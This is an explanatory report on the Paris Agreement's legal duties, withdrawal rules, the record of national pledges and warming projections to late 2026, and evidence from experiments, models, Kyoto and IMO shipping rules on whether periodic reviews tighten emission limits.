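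The temperature goal is also disputed. The treaty names both 2 °C and 1.5 °C, and the court treated 1.5 °C as the primary goal because the parties had emphasised it in decisions in 2021 and 2023. Rajamani notes that both decisions also reaffirmed the full range, as did the decision at Belém in November 2025, four months after the opinion. The dispute matters for pledges because a target that contributes enough to staying below 2 °C may not be enough for 1.5 °C.

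Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted to go further, arguing in a joint declaration that pledges must also address the production, licensing and subsidising of fossil fuels. The 2023 stocktake decision had called on governments to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, but later conferences did not repeat the call, despite Brazil's efforts at Belém.

Rajamani has the stronger argument on the wording of Article 4(3), because the court's reading makes it difficult to explain why the negotiators used a different verb. The two readings differ less in practice than in law, because the weaker pledge would stand under both. If the country in the example above replaced its limit of 60 million tonnes with one of 65 million, it would breach the agreement on the court's reading and fall short of an expectation on Rajamani's. She concludes that the opinion strengthened what the agreement requires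 on paper but left governments largely in control of its oversight system.

National courts may give the opinion more effect. In January 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully because its climate policy did not make a fair contribution to limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The court cited the opinion in support of that standard. A Brazilian federal court also quoted the opinion in a case about licensing coal-fired power plants, but a higher court overturned that ruling, and the merits have yet to be decided. The opinion has so far had less visible influence on the pledges. Rajamani found references to it only in recent pledges from small island states, such as Tuvalu and Vanuatu.

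A state could in principle bring a claim against another. The court held that every party has a legal interest in the others' main duties to limit emissions, so the claimant would not have to show it was specially affected. The claimant would still need a court with jurisdiction over the other state, and would have to prove a lack of effort or ambition, not just a missed target.

### Can a government leave?

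Under Article 28, a government must wait three years after joining before it can give notice to withdraw, and must then give one year's notice. The shortest possible membership is therefore four years, less than one full pledge cycle. The first members joined when the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, so they could leave no earlier than 4 November 2020. Under its latest notice, the United States could leave in January 2026.

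The waiting period gives other countries time to respond and may outlast a change of government, but it is short compared with the time allowed for meeting targets. A government that submits a pledge in 2025 for 2035 can withdraw long before then. Article 28 imposes no penalty for leaving, and unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement does not restrict trade with countries outside it. A state that leaves the parent climate convention also leaves the Paris Agreement. Rejoining is quicker, taking effect thirty days after a state formally joins again.

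Article 27 forbids reservations, so governments can't opt out of individual clauses. They have little need to, since a government that objects to a demanding target can usually choose a weaker one and stay in the agreement.

A state that withdraws no longer has to submit pledges, but it still has other climate duties. The court found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate with others. Foster observes that these duties still apply to the United States after it leaves.

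A party's compliance with the climate treaties suggests that it is also substantially meeting its duties under customary international law. A state outside the treaties can meet those duties by cooperating in an equivalent way, but it has to demonstrate that its policies are sufficient. No treaty sets a timetable for this, and the state may never have to make its case unless another state or a court challenges it.

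## Have Paris pledges and policies become stronger?

Governments promised more in their second round of pledges, in 2020–2022, than in their first, around 2015. The third round, due in 2025, brought little further improvement. If governments keep their current pledges, the world will warm by about 2.6 °C by 2100. Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reports that the world was heading for about 4 °C of warming before the Paris Agreement. Some of the difference comes from cheaper clean energy and revised methods rather than from the pledge cycle.

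### Who submitted, and when?

Nearly every government has taken part at some point. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) counts 195 parties with a pledge on record that September. Of these, 180 had submitted a new or updated pledge since their first, and 15 had not. (The 180 parties had submitted only 153 documents, because the European Union and its 27 members share one.)

The third round has been slower. More than 90 per cent of countries missed its deadline of 10 February 2025, according to National Herald's *UN warns progress too slow to avert worst climate impacts* (2025).

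| Date of count | Parties with a new pledge | Share of global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | About 30% |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 69% |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | About 78% |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 | 71% |

The December count comes from UNDP, the UN's development agency, and the others come from the UN climate secretariat. The share in the last row is lower than in December even though 26 more parties had submitted, probably because the secretariat had stopped counting the United States.

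Late pledges made it harder for governments to review each other's plans before the Belém conference in November 2025. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), published two weeks before the conference, warned that it covered too few pledges to draw conclusions about the world as a whole. China and the European Union submitted their pledges in the last six weeks before the conference. More than 50 other parties were expected to submit at the conference but postponed until 2026, for what UNDP calls political and operational reasons. At the end of 2025, UNDP listed only two members of the G20 group of large economies, India and Argentina, as still to submit.

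### Did each round promise more than the last?

A target for 2035 can set lower emissions than one for 2030 because the government has five more years to reach it, so the yearly pace of change is a better test of ambition. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) compares this pace across all three rounds of pledges for carbon dioxide from energy. The last column below shows what 100 units of emissions would become if each pace continued for eleven years, the time from 2024 to 2035.

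| Path | Yearly change | Emissions after eleven years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since 2010 | +1.1% | 113 |
| First-round pledges | +0.6% | 107 |
| Second-round pledges | About −1% | 90 |
| Third-round pledges | +0.4% | 104 |
| Third-round pledges, with all conditional targets met | −0.3% | 97 |

The second round of pledges turned slow growth in projected emissions into a decline. The third reversed much of that improvement, even if governments meet every target that depends on foreign funding or other conditions. Some of the reversal comes from the United States, because the IEA treats the US pledges of April 2021 and December 2024 as abandoned, whereas the second-round figure presumably includes the 2021 pledge.

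The new pledges of advanced economies imply that their energy emissions will fall by 5.5 per cent a year, while those of developing economies (a group that excludes the larger emerging markets) imply growth of 2.6 per cent a year. That is a very small improvement on the 2.7 per cent implied by developing economies' previous pledges and their past growth of 3.1 per cent.

The 64 parties that submitted new pledges by September 2025 look slightly better. This group included the United States but not China, India or the European Union. Its old pledges implied that its emissions would fall by about 1.1 per cent a year from 2019 to 2030, and its new ones imply a fall of about 1.3 per cent a year from 2030 to 2035. The share of these parties with targets covering the whole economy also rose, from 81 per cent in their previous pledges to 89 per cent.

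By November 2025, ten G20 members had submitted or announced targets for 2035, but none had strengthened its 2030 target, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). Two years earlier, in the first global stocktake, the parties had recognised that the 1.5 °C goal required deep emissions cuts by 2030.

### Warming projections in late 2026

Each year, UNEP compares pledges with the cuts needed to meet the temperature goals. The figures in its October 2026 edition, reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), are close to those in an independent assessment from November, Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026).

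| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Governments meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| They also meet long-term targets, such as net zero | 2.1 °C | 2.1 °C |
| They meet every target they have announced | – | 1.9 °C |

All of these projections are for 2100, so they depend heavily on what happens after 2035. The projection in UNEP's second row assumes that governments continue with similar efforts after their pledges expire. Adding long-term targets lowers the projection by half a degree, more than any change in UNEP's pledge projection since 2024. Most of those targets are decades away, and many governments don't yet have the policies to reach them.

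UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's 2025 data for at least part of its work, so the agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it looks.

Climate Action Tracker also uses a country's current policies instead of its pledge when the pledge would allow more emissions, which makes its projection less sensitive to new pledges. Suppose policies put a country on course to emit 70 million tonnes in 2035, while its pledge allows 80 million. Climate Action Tracker counts 70 million. If the government then tightens its pledge to 75 million, the projection doesn't change, although a simple sum of all pledges would fall by 5 million tonnes. A government can therefore meet, on paper, the expectation that each new pledge be stronger than the last without changing the projection.

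The UN climate secretariat estimated in October 2026 that, under national climate pledges, global emissions in 2035 would be 6 per cent below the 2019 level, or 9 per cent below if governments also meet their conditional targets, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). UNEP's estimate for 2035 is 11 to 15 per cent.

Most of that difference arises because UNEP compares 2035 emissions with those in 2025, while the secretariat compares them with those in 2019. Emissions in 2025 were an estimated 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, so UNEP's cut of 11 to 15 per cent would leave 49.6 to 52.0 billion. An earlier estimate in UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) implies a 2019 level of about 55.6 billion tonnes, including emissions from land use. If the secretariat still uses that level, its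 cuts of 6 and 9 per cent would leave 52.2 and 50.6 billion tonnes, almost the same as UNEP's range.

Either way, the total is far too high for the Paris temperature goals. UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid exceeding 1.5 °C. In its lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and has about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. For that, emissions would have to fall 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, to about 32 billion tonnes. Current pledges would leave them 17 to 20 billion tonnes higher. According to the secretariat's comparison, staying below 2 °C requires a 37 per cent cut from 2019 levels, about six times the cut in the unconditional pledges.

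The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) reports that the secretariat also estimates warming of 1.7 to 2.3 °C by the end of the century if governments meet both their pledges and their long-term targets. This is consistent with the 2.1 °C in the table, but both estimates depend on governments meeting those long-term targets.

### Why did UNEP's projection get worse?

UNEP's projection of warming if countries meet their pledges fell in 2025 and rose again in 2026. New pledges accounted for very little of either change.

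| UNEP report | Pledges met | Current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8 °C | 3.1 °C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5 °C | 2.8 °C |
| 2026 | 2.6 °C | 2.8 °C |

The abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1 °C of the 0.3 °C fall in the pledge projection to updated methods. The coming withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1 °C. That leaves roughly 0.1 °C for everything else, including rounding, and UNEP concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle".

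The US withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and UNEP then replaced the American pledge with a projection of emissions under current US policies. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the pledge and the US net-zero target adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C to projected warming. It had already removed both in 2025, and according to Common Dreams (2025), this was the main reason its projection including long-term targets rose from 2.1 to 2.2 °C that year. The projection returned to 2.1 °C in 2026.

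UNEP's other explanation is that researchers revised their estimates of past emissions upwards. Its 2025 report put emissions in 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes. The 2026 report implies about 58.5 billion for the same year, an increase of 0.8 billion tonnes without any change in behaviour. Such a revision can also raise the future emissions that pledges allow, because many pledges are percentage cuts from a past level. A 30 per cent cut from 100 million tonnes allows 70 million, but if the past figure is revised to 102 million, the same pledge allows 71.4 million.

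The total increase was probably about 0.1 °C. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) puts it at two-tenths of a degree Fahrenheit, which is consistent with a comparison to the upper end of the 2025 range. If that is the comparison, the US withdrawal accounts for more than half of the increase and the revised data for most of the rest. The Irish Times' *‘Sobering’: Carbon emissions from oil, gas and coal continue to rise* (2026) quotes UNEP as saying that the pledges other governments had submitted since the previous report made "a negligible difference".

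The US withdrawal also made the gap between what governments pledge and what their policies would achieve appear smaller in 2026, because the United States no longer had a pledge to compare with its policies. UNEP found little overall progress in bringing other governments' policies into line with their pledges.

The secretariat's estimates need the same care. In October 2025 it calculated that pledges would cut emissions by about 10 per cent by 2035, and in November it raised this to 12 per cent. A year later the figure was 6 per cent. The 2025 estimates included the American pledge and relied on assumptions about governments that had not yet submitted pledges. The November estimate ranged from 7 to 18 per cent, so a change of one or two points between reports means little.

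Climate Action Tracker offers the steadiest comparison. Its warming projection based only on 2030 and 2035 targets was 2.6 °C in 2024, the same in 2025 according to NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years*, and still 2.6 °C in November 2026. Its projection for current policies was 2.6 °C from 2021 to 2024 and is now 2.7 °C, mostly because of better data, but UNEP's policy projection fell from 3.1 to 2.8 °C in 2025. The two bodies therefore disagree about whether policies have recently become stronger, though neither shows any improvement in 2026.

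### Four countries

Nigeria has made its pledge stricter in form. It had previously pledged to cut emissions relative to a forecast, so a high forecast could make the target easier to meet. It now pledges to cut emissions to 32.2 per cent below their 2018 level by 2035, however fast its economy grows. The IEA describes Nigeria as one of the few developing economies with an ambitious pledge in line with its long-term target.

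China has also promised its first absolute cut in emissions, of 7 to 10 per cent by 2035. Outsiders can check this more easily than a target that moves with the size of the economy. But The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that analysts consider China's targets easily achievable. If they are right, China would have made this cut anyway, and the pledge is useful mainly because the government could tighten it later.

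Türkiye shows how a government can submit a new pledge without committing to do more. The Nation reports that, in UNEP's 2025 assessment, the new Turkish and Russian pledges appeared less ambitious than the countries' existing energy policies. If so, Türkiye could meet its target while its emissions rose. In 2025 it had the second-largest increase in emissions of any country, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns* (2026).

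The largest reversal was in the United States. Under President Biden, it pledged to cut emissions by at least 61 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035. By the time of UNEP's 2025 report, it had cut them by about 17 per cent. The Trump administration abandoned the target and left the agreement, so it did not have to defend a weaker pledge to the other parties.

At the same time, the US administration ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned, relaxed vehicle fuel-efficiency standards and ended tax credits for wind and solar projects, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the combined increase in all countries where emissions grew. UNEP attributes the rise to growing electricity demand and a rebound in coal power.

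The administration that gave notice of leaving the Paris Agreement also opposed the policies and could have repealed them while remaining a party, so the reversal should not be attributed to leaving. The agreement's duty to pursue domestic measures did not prevent the reversal.

### How much did the pledge cycle cause?

The most favourable comparison comes from the climate secretariat. It estimates that before the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for emissions in 2035 20 to 48 per cent above the 2019 level. With the pledges submitted by November 2025, they would be 12 per cent below it. If the 2026 estimate of 6 per cent below is used instead, emissions would still be 26 to 54 percentage points lower than on the pre-Paris path.

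That difference doesn't measure the treaty's effect. The secretariat took the higher range from three standard scenarios that climate scientists use for a world with weak climate policies or none. Even without the Paris Agreement, governments might have adopted stronger policies than those scenarios assume. The lower figure is a sum of promises, and the Turkish and American cases show that a promise can be weaker than existing policy or be dropped after an election.

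Projections of warming based on current policies avoid the second problem. They have fallen from around 4 °C before the agreement to 2.7 or 2.8 °C, a larger change than any caused by revised methods since 2024. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in this fall and in the growth of renewable energy.

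Clean technology is the main rival explanation. Since 2015, the world has added renewable electricity capacity three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean electricity met all the growth in global demand in 2025 and that electric vehicle sales were at record levels. Power companies have a reason to build solar when it is cheaper than coal, and cheaper batteries make electric cars attractive, whether or not a government has made a pledge.

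The two explanations overlap, as they did with substitutes for CFCs. Subsidies and targets create demand, which helps manufacturers lower their costs, and lower costs make the next target easier to accept. UNEP's 2026 report reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had reduced emissions. This is some evidence that national policies work, but governments may have adopted them for reasons other than the Paris Agreement, such as cutting air pollution, reducing fuel imports or building an industry.

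To isolate the Paris Agreement's effect, researchers would need to know what similar governments would have done without it. Almost every state joined within a few years, so there are few outsiders to compare, and those that stayed out or left had unusual politics. A before-and-after comparison is also unreliable, because solar and battery costs were falling over the same period.

As a rough test, if the pledge cycle were the main cause of the improvement, each round should have lowered the projections. The second round did coincide with stronger pledges. The third was the first to follow a global stocktake, and so the first in which the full cycle of review and renewal had operated, yet Climate Action Tracker's projection did not change. In its view, overall climate action has stalled for five years, while record growth in renewables has continued. Changes of government also matter. The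 United States made a new pledge in April 2021, three months after a new president took office, and abandoned its targets after another election.

Pledges may also follow domestic plans instead of driving them. In its 2025 report, the secretariat found that other national announcements, in areas such as renewable energy and hydrogen, would achieve significantly more than the targets in the pledges. A government that fears criticism for missing a target has a reason to promise less than it expects to deliver.

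There is better evidence that the cycle affects what governments write in their pledges. Of the 64 parties that had submitted by September 2025, 88 per cent reported that the stocktake had informed their pledge, and 80 per cent explained how. Almost all described the laws and policies that would support their targets, and 41 per cent cited a comprehensive climate law or decree. These are the governments' own accounts, from a minority that submitted early, and a government can cite the stocktake without changing any number in its pledge because of it.

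The pledge cycle has probably contributed to lower emissions by giving officials a recurring deadline and campaigners a public target to cite, but the available evidence is not enough to estimate by how much. The evidence is strongest for an effect on the coverage and clarity of pledges, weaker for an effect on policies, and very weak for the claim that the latest round reduced projected warming.

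### What did COP31 decide about pledges?

COP31, the next annual climate conference, met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, shortly after the UNEP and secretariat reports showed how little the new pledges would achieve. It did not adopt a collective call for stronger pledges. The Turkish and Australian presidencies had proposed two overarching decisions, together called the Antalya Pact, but the talks ended on 22 November without consensus, so the pact has no standing (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026).

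The last draft reaffirmed the 1.5 °C goal, accepted that warming would exceed it and called for deep and rapid cuts in emissions. It did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026). The European Union refused to endorse the draft, saying it risked going back on earlier commitments and gave too much weight to carbon capture. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (2026) gives a different account from sources in the conference presidency, who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the European Union then objected to trade provisions.

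A separate negotiation on cutting emissions, the Mitigation Work Programme, also ended without a decision. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group, blames this on objections from Saudi Arabia and Russia (Down To Earth, *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues*, 2026).

The pact could not have changed any government's pledge, so its failure affected political pressure more than legal obligations. Campaigners and other governments lost a new statement they could have cited when arguing for stronger 2035 targets.

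The parties did agree on 36 other agenda items. One of them, a 2027–2028 work programme on climate finance, could affect pledges indirectly. It includes the duty of developed countries to fund developing ones, and some governments will meet their conditional targets only if that funding arrives. Conditional targets make up the difference between the secretariat's estimates of 6 and 9 per cent, or about 1.7 billion tonnes in 2035. The Centre for Science and Environment regards the finance decision as largely procedural.

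The second global stocktake also began in Antalya, according to ABC Color's *Simon Stiell destaca "importantes avances" en la COP31 pese a su colapso* (2026). Negotiators will return to the unresolved issues at COP32 in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

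## Does a fixed review date by itself produce tighter limits?

A fixed review date probably does not produce tighter limits by itself. It makes governments reconsider their goals, but they seem to tighten binding limits mainly when a stricter limit has become cheap to meet, or when it will apply unless they stop it. The evidence comes from an experiment, several models and two other treaties.

The Paris record can't settle the question, because nobody can observe what governments would have pledged without reviews. An experiment can compare pledges made with and without reviews, although the pledges come from students rather than governments.

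### A laboratory test of pledge and review

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of five. Each player received five black poker chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, plus a separate fund of €19. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to the group, and each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero when the group contributed all 100. The instructions did not mention climate change.

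A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up red ones. Suppose a group has contributed 60 chips and one player considers adding a red chip, which would cost that player €1. The chip would pay each player €0.05 and lower the risk by two percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each of them on average. The group would gain €2.25, but the player who contributed the chip would get only €0.45. Each player leaves with €24 if they all contribute everything, compared with €14.50 if they all keep their chips.

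The players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and made their contributions in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see them. In three versions of the game, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), but the grades did not affect payouts.

| When players graded each other | Average target proposed, compared with no grading | Average grade received | Group contributions, lowest to highest |
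|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 35–78 chips |
| After pledging | 13 chips higher | 2.1 | 54–85 |
| Between the two contribution stages | 6 higher, not statistically significant | 3.3 | 30–92 |
| After contributing | 13 higher | 3.6 | 25–95 |

In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than contributions. Only grading at the end came close to a statistically significant effect on contributions, which were 19 per cent higher than without grading. The average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Players graded at the end saw their grades after making all their decisions, so any effect came from knowing the grades were coming.

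Players' expectations of each other mattered more than their own promises. Players gave about 0.8 chips more for each extra chip they expected the others to contribute on average, but only about 0.3 more for each extra chip they had pledged. This made free riders especially damaging, because other players reduced their contributions after seeing someone give very little. In the six groups that contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, an average of 1.66 players per group gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful groups.

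The grades also suggest why a government might pledge cautiously. Before anyone had contributed, a higher pledge earned a better grade. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades.

The experiment is a better test of a single review than of a repeating cycle. Each group played for money only once, so nobody entered a second round with a reputation to protect or cheaper technology. With only 39 groups, it could also have missed a moderate effect on contributions. Real governments face voters and courts, which might make reviews more effective, but their pledges are harder to compare than the experiment's chips. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that review did harm, and they recommended combining it with other agreements, including the HFC amendment then under negotiation.

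### What do the models predict?

Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, models the choice between the Kyoto and Paris designs. In each period, a country's payoff is:

a × (all countries' emission cuts) − (b/2) × (own cut − own clean-energy capacity)² − (c/2) × (own new investment)²

Here a is the benefit one country gets from one unit of cuts anywhere, and b and c determine how fast costs rise. New investment adds to the country's clean-energy capacity in the next period.

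A country acting alone keeps cutting until the next unit costs more than a, so it cuts its clean capacity plus a/b. In the best joint outcome for n countries, each cuts its clean capacity plus n × a/b, because each unit benefits all of them. With ten countries, no clean capacity, and a and b both equal to 1, each country would cut 1 unit alone and 10 units in the best joint outcome.

In the model's version of Kyoto, countries trade concessions and reach a deal that gives everyone's interests equal weight. Under pledge and review, each country gives less weight to the others' interests. If the same countries take part in both, pledge and review produces smaller emissions cuts, less investment and lower welfare.

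If countries can stay out, the result can reverse because a less demanding agreement attracts more members. For example, ten countries cutting 10 units each cut 100 units in total, while forty countries cutting 4 each cut 160. The Kyoto design does better when there are few possible members or when enough countries would join a demanding agreement anyway.

The timing of reviews also matters in the model. By the end of a commitment period, countries have built more clean-energy capacity, so larger cuts make sense, and a long period delays those cuts. If the period is too short, countries invest less because they expect their new capacity to affect what they have to concede in the next negotiation. More frequent reviews could therefore slow the investment that makes tightening affordable.

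These results depend on strong assumptions. The countries differ only in their starting capacity and energy needs, and most of the analysis assumes that they keep their pledges. Countries in the model tighten at a review because cuts have become cheaper, so the results don't show that scrutiny alone would persuade a reluctant government.

Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, compare the Paris and Kyoto designs in a related model and reach a less favourable conclusion about Paris. The Paris design again attracts the larger coalition, but in many of the economies they consider, the Kyoto design makes some countries better off and none worse off, so more members don't always make up for weaker commitments.

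Trade measures could ease that trade-off. Harstad's earlier summary of his model, *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), suggests that linking trade to climate policy may let a coalition adopt more ambitious bargaining without losing too many members. This is consistent with Barrett's view that trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol.

Neither model simulates what happens when governments respond to each other's broken promises. Sælen (2020), in *Under what conditions will the Paris process produce a cycle of increasing*, does this with a model in which states' willingness to do more depends on what others promise and deliver. He varied four things:

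- how strongly governments respond to each other's promises and actions
- how fully they comply with their own promises
- how much they trust the reviews of individual countries
- how much they trust the global stocktake

In the model, the pledge cycle raised ambition enough to meet the 2 °C goal only under "a very restricted set of conditions". At a minimum, governments had to strengthen their 2030 targets in 2020 by 4 per cent of global emissions, or about 2.3 billion tonnes a year at the 2025 level. Even that might not have been enough.

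### The case for repeated pledging

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, emphasises in *Catalytic cooperation* (2018) that countries differ in how much they want to act and that early action can make later action easier. Cutting emissions can also bring a country private benefits, such as cleaner air. Hale rejects the assumption that climate cooperation is mainly a problem of free riding. On his account, an agreement can start with willing countries and draw in others as their costs fall.

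Suppose a clean technology costs 100, and each country that adopts it lowers the price for the rest by 10. The most that five countries would pay for it is 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60. Only the first would buy at the original price, but its purchase lowers the price enough for the second to buy, and eventually all five have it. If the second country would pay only 85, the process would stop after the first. Early movers help most when another country is almost willing to act.

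A recurring pledge date can help this process by giving governments a regular occasion to promise what has recently become affordable. It may also build domestic support. Officials gain experience preparing targets, clean-energy companies gain a reason to lobby for stronger ones, and voters may come to expect each pledge to improve on the last.

*From gridlock to ratchet* argues that competition from trading partners can discourage a country from acting on climate change, but that this pressure may ease when those partners also commit to act. Political ties can then support cooperation, especially if commitments grow gradually. A single laboratory round could not capture this effect of repeated pledging.

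The explanations lead to different predictions:

| What to look for | If review is the main cause | If falling costs are the main cause | If pledges have little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Policies become stronger around reviews | Policies become stronger when prices fall, whatever the date | Pledges change but policies don't |
| Sectors | Improvement wherever reviewers press for it | Most improvement where clean technology is cheap | Improvement mainly on paper |
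| Countries | Governments under more scrutiny do more than similar governments under less | Later adopters follow once costs reach their level | New targets match what governments already planned |

A good test would compare similar countries or industries that faced different reviews but the same technology prices. Evidence that governments adopted stronger policies after specific criticism would also support the case for review. To support the argument about norms, researchers would need to show that repeated pledging increased domestic support, not just that countries where support was already high pledged more often.

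The Paris record fits the explanation based on costs best, since renewable energy kept growing while pledges stalled.

Stankovic, Hovi and Skodvin (2023), in *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance*, warn that pressure for stronger pledges may also widen the gap between what governments promise and what they deliver. NewClimate Institute's *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies* found that almost a quarter of the countries it analysed had raised their targets without first adopting sufficient policies. Some did not yet have the policies to meet their original pledges. If other governments respond to actions more than promises, as the players did, a country that raises its target and then misses it could weaken the next round.

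### Kyoto's 2014 review

The Kyoto Protocol combined a review date with an easier way to tighten targets. In the Doha Amendment of December 2012, developed countries set new targets meant to cut their combined emissions by at least 18 per cent from 1990 levels over 2013–2020. The decision adopting the amendment required each of them to revisit its target by 2014 and linked this review to a more ambitious combined cut of 25 to 40 per cent by 2020.

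The amendment let a country propose a stricter target for itself without another round of ratification. The new target was adopted unless more than three-quarters of the parties present and voting objected, and it bound the country from the following January. This made it easy for a willing country to do more, but other governments still could not require it to.

No developed country appears to have tightened its Kyoto target as a result. The targets that entered into force were those in the 2012 text. The easier procedure was part of the same amendment, which was ratified so late that it took effect only on the last day of 2020. A stricter target adopted that day would have become binding after the period ended.

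The slow ratification does not fully explain the result, because governments could have announced stricter targets in 2014 and met them voluntarily, but they had little competitive reason to do so. Harstad notes that seven of the Protocol's initial signatories had said they would not contribute to its second period. The governments that stayed would have accepted stricter targets while major competitors had none under Kyoto. They were also already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, so an extra cut in 2014 might have looked like a premature concession.

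### How shipping tightened its efficiency standards

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a better record of tightening. Governments negotiate changes to it at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency. In July 2011, they voted 49 to 5 to add an efficiency standard for new ships to the treaty's air-pollution annex. The standard uses the Energy Efficiency Design Index, which measures how much carbon dioxide a ship is designed to emit for each tonne of cargo capacity it moves one nautical mile.

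The parties used tacit acceptance, which meant the amendment would take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, objected within a set period. The standard entered into force in January 2013, less than eighteen months after the vote, while the Doha Amendment, which needed ratification, took eight years.

The standard scheduled a series of cuts from the starting limit. For most large cargo ships, the cut was 10 per cent for ships ordered from 2015 and 20 per cent from 2020, with a 30 per cent cut due in 2025. A starting limit of 10 grams per tonne-mile would fall to 9, then 8, then 7.

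The rules also scheduled two reviews of the available technology, at the start of 2015 and in the middle of 2022. The first left the cuts due in 2020 largely unchanged. In November 2020, before the second review, the parties brought the 2025 step forward to April 2022 for several types of ship, including container ships and large gas carriers. They also increased the cut to 50 per cent for the largest container ships, so a limit of 7 grams due in 2025 would become 5 grams in 2022. Tankers and bulk carriers kept the original date.

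This tightened a binding limit, but the review date did not determine when the tightening happened. Many new container ships were already more efficient than the 2025 step required, so an earlier date would have cost their builders little. The parties were negotiating from cuts already scheduled, so if the 2020 talks had failed, the original 30 per cent cut would still have applied in 2025.

The environmental effect is harder to establish. The index covers only new ships and does not cap the fleet's total emissions, which can rise if trade grows. Owners would also have had reason to buy efficient ships anyway, because fuel is one of their largest costs.

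### Why did the shipping carbon-price plan stall?

In 2023, governments at the IMO revised their long-term climate strategy, as the 2018 version had scheduled. According to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, they replaced the goal of a 50 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 with net zero by or around that year. The strategy did not bind shipowners, so governments still had to agree on rules to achieve it.

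The proposed rules, known as the Net-Zero Framework, would limit greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel. The limits would become stricter between 2028 and 2035. Each year would have two levels, and ships that missed them would buy "remedial units" at a price that depended on which level they missed. The money would go into a fund to reward low-emission ships and help developing countries.

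Governments approved the draft in April 2025 and planned to adopt it that October. BIMCO explains that MARPOL amendments normally take effect at least sixteen months after adoption, and the drafters set the dates to allow for this. The rules would have entered into force in late 2027, and ships would have started monitoring their emissions under them on 1 January 2028.

The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. The framework would then have taken effect only after enough governments had accepted it, so its start date would have been uncertain. BIMCO points out that some of the framework's deadlines might have passed before it became law.

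The meeting never voted on that proposal. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, as Bureau Veritas' *Marine environment protection committee* records. Adopting a MARPOL amendment requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting, which would have been 71 of those 106. Some of the 57 parties that voted to adjourn may have wanted more time rather than no carbon price, but only 49 voted against the delay, which suggests that adoption would have failed that day.

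Tacit acceptance may have made the fight before adoption more intense, because opponents could not count on stopping the framework later by declining to ratify it. Preventing adoption was simpler than gathering enough formal objections afterward. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* notes that states with more than half of registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting.

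The one-year delay did not produce agreement. In spring 2026, governments allowed further amendments and scheduled extra talks for September and November, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026). The United States opposed mandatory payments, while China and Norway proposed additional incentives for cleaner fuels. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026), Japan and several Middle Eastern countries wanted shipowners to be able to meet some obligations by financing clean-shipping projects directly.

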